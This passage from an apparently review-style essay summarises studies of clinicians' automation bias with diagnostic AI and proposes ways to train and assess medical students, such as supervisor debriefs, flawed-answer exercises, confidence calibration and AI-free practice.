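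Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested selective prediction with 259 hospital clinicians, who treated fictional versions of real patients with severe breathing problems. The AI rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur together. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the conditions the AI got wrong or would have withheld.

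| Treatment decisions | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and more than they did with no AI at all. A hospital that already uses such a tool would therefore probably gain from withholding, while one without any AI might see more missed treatments in the cases where the tool withholds its prediction.

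Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions they could still see may also have drawn their attention to other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

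The experiment probably shows the best case for selective prediction, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real tool has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. It would still show some errors made with high confidence, and users might trust those more because they expect the tool to withhold uncertain predictions.

### Explanations that help or persuade

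An explanation is supposed to let users check the AI's reasoning and reject it when it is faulty. If it works, users should accept more correct advice and less wrong advice, rather than merely being persuaded to accept more of both.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested different kinds of AI explanation on 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. For some images they saw only the AI's suggestion, and for others they also saw a written explanation, a heatmap, or both.

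Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats. But when the AI was wrong, people with only a written explanation were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Text also made them more willing to accept correct advice when the explanation was poor, so it seems to have persuaded people more than it helped them detect errors.

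Participants were especially likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when the explanation contained mostly correct information, about 10% more likely than when they saw no explanation. The misleading explanations in the trial by Teng and colleagues worked in a similar way.

Participants nevertheless liked written explanations best. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate. Designers who choose a format by user preference could therefore pick the one that misleads users most. However, text did not clearly make participants more certain. When they agreed that a finding was present, they said "definitely" instead of "maybe" about equally often with every format.

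Heatmaps may have helped because people could check the text against the image. If the text described fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlighted the right shoulder, something was wrong. A written case has no image to check against. The closest equivalent is to mark the sentences the AI relied on, as the autism tool ADIS did, but Leroy and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy with it. Explanations also slowed decisions, which averaged 36 seconds without an explanation and 43 seconds with a text explanation.

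Newer work, including the dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, raises the same concern. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with diagnoses even though the explanations contained errors, and it recommends evaluating persuasiveness separately from correctness. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of a tool built to explain its reasoning, warns that junior clinicians may still treat the tool's output as a verified conclusion.

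### Asking users to judge the AI

A tool can also prompt users to judge whether its advice is right. This should keep them from accepting the advice automatically, and it adds only one question per case.

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested trust calibration with 20 physicians in Japan. Each had three minutes per case to read a patient's history and an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, then listed up to three diagnoses of their own. The AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in half of the 20 cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis.

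Those who did the exercise were right in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit or a larger harm.

The physicians' judgments of the AI were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They accepted 87 of 100 lists that contained the diagnosis, but also 64 of 100 that did not. The question gave them no new information, so physicians who didn't know the diagnosis had little basis for an answer. Physicians who judged a list correctly also diagnosed the patient correctly more often (54.5% compared with 20.8%). This doesn't show that judging the list helped, because someone who recognizes appendicitis can both diagnose it and see whether it is on the list.

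A more demanding exercise may work better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews designs that make users stop and think before they accept advice. It describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on AI when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong than when they received ordinary explanations. However, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and a busy student can easily switch to a chatbot without these steps. A general warning bothers users less and, in the experiments by Vicente and Matute, probably reduced the errors people carried over from an AI.

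### Responsibility and reminders

People may check advice more carefully if they know they are responsible for the result. Liu and Wu tested this with 96 licensed physicians, who diagnosed ten written cases. After giving a first diagnosis for each case, the physicians saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the advice. One group received no statement about responsibility. The other three were told, respectively, that the physician was fully responsible, that physicians and AI developers shared responsibility equally, or that responsibility depended on the situation. Physicians in this last group also received reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

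The published calibration figures don't show whether physicians were too sure or not sure enough. The last column of the table is based on the assumption they were too sure.

| Responsibility | Right diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59% | 15 points | 74% |
| Physician fully responsible | 60% | 19 points | 79% |
| Shared equally | 50% | 38 points | 88% |
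| Reminders at disagreement | 72% | 4 points | 76% |

The assumption is most plausible for the group with shared responsibility, because a 38-point gap in the other direction would mean an average confidence of about 12%. If it holds for all four groups, the least accurate physicians were also the most confident. The claim predicts this pattern for AI-only learners, but here it appeared among qualified doctors who all had the same AI. The groups differed only in how the researchers described and displayed responsibility. The group with shared responsibility was significantly worse calibrated than the group with no statement, but its lower accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

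Liu and Wu suggest that people check less when they share responsibility, though they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. Full responsibility did not help either. The reminders significantly improved accuracy and calibration, perhaps because they came when a physician had to choose between two diagnoses.

The physicians with reminders and those with shared responsibility changed their diagnoses about equally often. Their initial accuracy did not differ significantly, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The reminders therefore seem to have affected which advice physicians accepted more than how much they accepted. Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so readers can't check this against the four outcomes of advice.

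Reminders that appear when the physician and the AI disagree also can't help when they make the same mistake, which is likely on cases that are hard for both. Liu and Wu add that users might ignore the reminders over time, as people do with frequent alarms.

### Few tests with students

Most of these experiments tested people who had already qualified, and few compared participants' confidence with their accuracy.

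| Study | Design tested | Participants | Confidence compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Order of work | Physicians, over half of them residents | No |
| Yan | Order of work | Trainee teachers | Yes |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | Displayed AI confidence | Health professionals | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Withheld predictions | Hospital clinicians | No |
| Kayser and colleagues | Explanations | Doctors and medical students | No |
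| Sakamoto and colleagues | Judging the AI | Physicians | No |
| Liu and Wu | Responsibility | Licensed physicians | Yes |

After the cases, at least 96% of physicians in each group told Everett and colleagues that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. But the researchers did not ask how sure the physicians were of each answer. Of these medical studies, only the experiment by Kayser and colleagues included medical students, and the researchers analysed them together with doctors.

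Results from qualified doctors may not carry over to students, because several of these designs ask users to compare the AI's advice with their own knowledge. Yan's trainee teachers had some knowledge to draw on. Judging from the published comparison, those without AI were right on about half of the scenarios, whereas guessing both parts of the answer would succeed only one time in 16. The medical students in the trial by Teng and colleagues were probably guessing. If they had written down an answer before reading a misleading explanation, they would have had little reason to prefer their guess to the explanation.

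## Training and assessing clinicians who will work with AI

Students need medical knowledge to recognize bad advice, and they still have to get it from their training because redesigning the tool doesn't provide it. A course about AI isn't enough either, since the physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had completed one and still scored lower when some of the advice was wrong. Teachers have proposed ways to question students about their use of AI, exercises with deliberate mistakes, and exams with and without AI, but most of these ideas are still only recommendations.

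### A conversation with a supervisor

In the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin proposed DEFT-AI, a method for supervisors to question learners about both the patient and the AI. The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on using AI.

Suppose a student sees a 58-year-old woman who has had a dry cough for six weeks, and tells a supervisor that she has asthma. The supervisor first asks for a summary of the case and the diseases the student considered before opening a chatbot. The student had thought of a lingering viral infection but dropped the idea when the chatbot suggested asthma. The supervisor then asks what the student typed. The student had entered the cough, the patient's age and a normal chest X-ray, but not her medicines, and had asked no follow-up questions.

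The student and supervisor then review the evidence. The cough is worse at night, which fits asthma, but the patient has never wheezed and has no allergies. The supervisor asks what the chatbot might have got wrong, and the student realizes that its answer couldn't account for anything the student had left out. The supervisor may also ask the student to present the next patient without AI, to see how much of the reasoning is the student's own.

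During feedback, the student speaks first and says they should have read the medicine list, which shows that the patient started an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, two months ago. The supervisor adds that the student stopped looking for other causes once the chatbot had supplied one. The supervisor then briefly explains that ACE inhibitors can cause a dry cough weeks or months after the first dose, and that the cough usually goes away when the patient changes to another type of drug. For the next two weeks, the supervisor recommends that the student list possible causes, including medicines, before opening the chatbot, and then ask it for evidence against its own suggestion.

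If the supervisor had just named the ACE inhibitor, that would have corrected the diagnosis, but the student would probably have left out the next patient's medicines too. The method depends on students being honest about how they used the AI. In the American Medical Association's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, Dr. Lomis says that very few of the residents she talks to use AI to get a quick answer, but residents may not readily admit to an educator that they do.

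Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, proposes a similar conversation for cases where the student and the AI disagree. In one invented example, a student wants to send home a 52-year-old woman whose chest pain is sharp, changes with her position and returns when the student presses on her chest. Her electrocardiogram is normal, but the hospital's software rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admission. Heslin points out that neither is necessarily mistaken, because the software may lack the examination findings or have a lower threshold for recommending admission. Suggested questions for the student include how confident they are, what would change that confidence, and what would happen if each recommendation turned out to be wrong. Heslin calls for research on whether the method works in practice.

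### Dividing tasks or interweaving them

Abdulnour and colleagues also distinguish two styles of working with AI. A "centaur" keeps the critical decisions and hands other tasks to the AI. A "cyborg" works with the AI throughout a task, going back and forth to refine the result. They recommend the centaur style for risky or uncertain tasks and the cyborg style for well-defined, low-risk ones.

A centaur would take the coughing patient's history and list possible causes without the chatbot, then ask it which of her medicines can cause a cough. A cyborg might write her an information leaflet with the chatbot, each revising the other's sentences.

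The difficulty for a beginner is knowing which tasks are risky, since a six-week cough looks routine. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, argue that this kind of misclassification is the real problem behind what others call misuse. Their framework, SCAN, has four categories:

- **Substitute:** the AI does a task that the learner doesn't know how to do.
- **Complement:** a learner with real expertise and the AI achieve something neither could alone.
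- **Aid:** the AI supports a learner who still does the reasoning.
- **Non-negotiable:** the learner needs help from a human expert.

Learners who misjudge their own knowledge will put tasks in the wrong category. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students examining virtual patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their own performance. In another study, 80 teams treated simulated patients. Their diagnostic accuracy ranged from 23% to 74% and their confidence from 71% to 86%. Discussing the case as a team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but didn't close it. Students like these can't be relied on to choose the right style, so a supervisor would have to choose for them at first. SCAN is a theory, and nobody has yet tested its predictions on learners.

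### A pilot with 185 students

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried out an exercise with second-year students who had not yet started their clinical rotations. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students worked on a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

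Of the 185 students, 65 (35%) became more accurate, 26 (14%) became less accurate and 94 (51%) stayed the same. The overall improvement was statistically significant. The 26 aren't an exact count of students who followed wrong advice, because some of them may have changed their ranking for other reasons, and students outside that group may have swapped one wrong diagnosis for another without losing marks.

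The researchers compared the students only with themselves, not with a group that ranked the diagnoses twice without a chatbot, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the case again. The students who started with the lowest scores gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and some may have done unusually badly the first time. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, a nonrandomized trial of software that writes up students' conversations with patients, includes the same warning about its weaker students.

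Students whose accuracy had changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy had stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. But the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, not whether it had helped. A student who changed the ranking because of the chatbot should report a strong influence in both cases. To find out whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have needed to ask students how sure they were of each ranking.

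The researchers recommend combining lectures on AI with practice cases and a teacher-led discussion. The pilot can't show whether the lecture reduced the harm, because every student attended it.

### Practising on flawed answers

According to ICT&health's *Experts warn* (2025), an editorial in BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine from a team at the University of Missouri recommends that teachers give students AI answers that mix correct statements with deliberate errors. The students would accept, change or reject each part after checking it against primary evidence, such as the original studies.

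The reason, according to Virginia Tech Carilion School of Medicine's *The Real Risk*, a teacher's commentary on the editorial, is that general warnings don't prevent automation bias. Its root cause is too much trust, so students need practice in questioning answers. This may be too pessimistic about warnings, since they probably reduced errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but a warning doesn't show a student what a wrong answer looks like.

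If students also state their confidence, the exercise can train calibration. In one possible session, a student works through 20 written cases, and the AI's answer is wrong in six of them. For each case, the student writes down a diagnosis and a percentage for how sure they are. They read the AI's answer, check whatever they want to check, and revise both the diagnosis and the percentage. Then they see the correct diagnosis with an explanation. At the end, the software shows the student's calibration curve, which might come from results like these:

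| Final confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

This student is well calibrated except when nearly certain. The teacher then checks the student's first diagnoses for those ten answers. In five, the student had named the same disease as the AI before seeing its answer, and all five were right. In the other five, the student had switched to the AI's diagnosis, and only two were right. This gives the student a practical rule to be less sure after switching to a diagnosis they had not thought of themselves.

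Five switches are too few to be sure of that rule, so the student would need to repeat the session and combine the results. Rahnev found that measures of discrimination need about 100 answers per person, which suggests at least five sessions.

Researchers have tested parts of this session separately. Answering first protected the trainee teachers in Yan's study from misleading advice, and corrections improved the accuracy of the interns in Staal and colleagues' study. Tsim and colleagues cite a trial in which a tool for calibrating confidence improved the quality of beginners' reasoning in simulations. These studies don't show that the whole session would make students better calibrated when they use AI on a ward.

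The session could also make students too suspicious. A student who learns to distrust an AI that is wrong in six cases out of 20 may reject good advice from one that is wrong in one case out of 50. Teachers could reduce this risk by telling students how many errors they planted, varying the number between sessions, and counting how often students reject good advice.

### Tests with and without AI

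Students who practise with AI may still be unable to diagnose without it, so schools need to test students both with and without it. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says schools should first establish what students can do without AI, then gradually let them use it. His interview appears in the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Artificial intelligence in medical education*.

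The Missouri team also recommends supervised practical exams, taken without AI, on physical examination, communication, teamwork and professional judgment. Unlike those skills, diagnosis is something students can hand over to a chatbot, so to detect never-skilling in diagnosis, a school also has to give them cases to diagnose without AI.

For work done with AI, the team suggests grading the reasoning as well as the final answer. A chatbot can write out the reasoning too, so an oral exam would be more informative than a written answer. *Questions on AI in education* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health, describes a version of this at Johns Hopkins, where students diagnose AI-generated cases and then defend their decisions in a dialogue with the AI. Students practice arguing for a diagnosis this way, but they may get misleading feedback if the AI is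 wrong about the case.

Testing students with an AI that is sometimes wrong comes closest to the work they will do later. Heslin suggests simulations in which the AI contradicts the learner, followed by immediate feedback. Examiners would have to score students' responses to good and bad advice separately, because a student who rejected all the AI's advice would catch every error.

Exams that test whether individual students can reject wrong AI advice would need to include many wrong suggestions. If an exam has only four, a student who rejects wrong advice 70% of the time has a 35% chance of rejecting no more than two. A student who rejects it only half the time has a 31% chance of rejecting at least three. The weaker student could easily get the better result, so an exam with so few wrong suggestions can show how a whole class responds to wrong advice but shouldn't decide whether one student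 passes.

Examiners can score confidence too, if the rule doesn't reward bluffing as the score used by He and colleagues did. The Brier score has this property. If a student has a probability *p* of being right and states a confidence of *f*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²

The expected penalty is lowest when the student's stated confidence, *f*, equals their actual chance of being right, *p*. A student with a 75% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.19 for saying 75%, and 0.25 for saying either 50% or 100%. Students therefore get the best average score by reporting their confidence honestly.

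When there is a pass mark, a student who expects to fall just short has a reason to exaggerate their confidence and hope for luck. The Brier score also mixes knowledge with calibration, so an overconfident student can outscore a well-calibrated one who knows less. For both reasons, confidence scores are probably more useful as feedback during the course than as part of a final grade.

### Regular practice without AI

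Clinicians who pass a test without AI may still lose the skills it measured. In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues look to aviation for a solution. Their team includes eye specialists and Lufthansa flight-safety staff.

As cockpits became more automated, some younger pilots came to depend on the autopilot and lacked the skill and confidence to fly by hand. A senior pilot called them "children of the magenta line", after the computer-generated line on their displays. In 2013, the pilots of an Asiana Airlines flight relied on the automatic throttle to control the plane's speed and did not realize they had set it up incorrectly. The plane slowed too much to stay in the air and crashed at San Francisco.

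Airlines now encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low. Pilots also practise in simulators, for at least 48 hours every three years in the European Union. Ong and colleagues suggest that clinicians should likewise handle a minimum number of cases without AI, and that hospitals should record the results to see whether skills are declining. They also propose "surprise breaks" from AI and simulations in which the AI fails. They suggest restricting beginners' use of AI until they reach basic competence.

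The argument rests mostly on aviation. The main clinical example of lost skill is the Polish colonoscopy study, which later studies have not confirmed. In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, Lazarus (2026) rejects another doctor's autopilot metaphor. Ong and colleagues themselves note that patients vary more than aircraft do, and that pilots may use automatic landing systems only within certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind. An LLM has no such limits and can give a confident but wrong answer without any alarm. This makes the comparison less exact, but it is also a reason for doctors to keep more of their skill than pilots do.

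A more serious objection to practising without AI is that future doctors will seldom have to work without it. Wachter accepts this for some kinds of knowledge. He doesn't think students need to memorize the Krebs cycle, a series of chemical reactions in cells, or learn how ten different seizure drugs work. But he thinks they still need to be expert in diagnosis, "at least for now", because people have to be reasonably good at a task to work well with an AI on it.

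If doctors practise without AI so that they can catch its errors, the value of that practice depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose practice raises the share of errors that a doctor catches from 30% to 50%. This would help about 33 more patients in every 1,000 if the AI is wrong in one case out of six, but only two more if it is wrong in one case out of 100. The case for regular AI-free practice among experienced doctors therefore weakens as AI improves, unless the remaining errors are especially dangerous. Students have a further reason to practise without AI, because they are still acquiring the knowledge they need to catch errors.

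Turning off the AI can also harm patients whose doctors need it. A hospital can avoid this by hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. The doctor gets unaided practice, the hospital gets a record of unaided performance, and the patient still benefits from the AI. Wachter similarly suggests an AI that occasionally asks clinicians for their opinion before showing its answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first took about a minute longer per case.

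Clinicians may not keep this up voluntarily. In the AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*, Alahdab points out that physicians have little time, which makes it easy to fall back on AI, and that over-reliance is hard to notice when it starts. Students may be more willing. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence Into a Medical Curriculum* found that new students in 2025 placed more value on being able to function without AI than those who started in 2024, but only 16 and 21 students answered the two surveys, from classes of 80.

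### What schools and accreditors ask for

The share of US and Canadian medical schools that include AI in their curriculum rose from 53% in 2023 to 77% in 2024, according to the AAMC's *Artificial Intelligence Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. Yet in a 2026 survey cited by Tsim and colleagues, 97.1% of graduate trainees said they had received no formal instruction in AI, while 85.5% used it for clinical decisions, academic writing or research. Many of these trainees probably finished medical school before their schools taught AI.

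The AAMC has published the national AI competencies it planned to release in fall 2026, under the title *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*. The framework is for teaching safe, effective and responsible use of AI at every stage of medical education, and schools can decide how to apply it. Schools previously had to choose between competing lists. *What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), a review of proposed competencies for medical students, describes the recommendations as fragmented.

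The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits US MD programs against the national standards in *Functions and Structure* (2026). According to Lecturio's *Prepping for Your LCME Site Visit?*, the LCME approved in principle in February 2025 a revised standard that requires schools to teach the appropriate use of AI in diagnosis and patient management. Lecturio sells products to medical schools, so it has an interest in making the new rules sound demanding. A school could meet a requirement to teach appropriate use without testing whether its students can reject wrong AI advice.

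Some schools have made their own rules. At Virginia Tech Carilion, residents must write their own notes for six months and pass a review with a faculty mentor before they may use an AI scribe. The teacher who describes this rule doubts that six months is enough. At the University of Virginia, students in a basic clinical course already learn to list possible diagnoses using AI alongside traditional resources. Nobody has compared the two approaches, so it is unclear whether supervised early use does harm.

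Speakers at the AAMC's annual meeting on November 7, 2026 urged school leaders to quickly change what they teach, according to the AAMC's *As AI takes on a bigger role in medical care*. Schools that follow this advice will have to choose their methods before good trials exist. They could still help produce the evidence by introducing a new exercise in a randomly chosen half of their student groups first and giving all the groups the same test.

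### The cost in teachers' time

Teachers need some training themselves, but daily supervision takes more of their time. AACOM, the association of US osteopathic medical schools, offers them online modules on AI that should take less than 15 minutes each. If a supervisor has four students who each see three patients a day, a five-minute DEFT-AI conversation about every patient takes an hour a day. One conversation per student takes 20 minutes, which is more realistic on a busy ward.

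The supervisor then has to choose which patient to discuss. Choosing cases where the student and the AI disagree, as Heslin suggests, would miss those where both made the same mistake. A supervisor could alternate between disagreements and cases where the student was very sure, because students are least likely to bring up wrong answers they were confident in.

Calibration exercises need less of a teacher's time once someone has written the cases. If each case takes an hour to write and check, 100 cases take 100 hours, but a school can use them for several years. The software can show the corrections, as it did for the interns in the Dutch X-ray experiment. A 20-minute meeting with each student about their calibration curve would add 50 hours for a class of 150. Teachers could save most of that time by meeting only with students whose most confident answers were often wrong.
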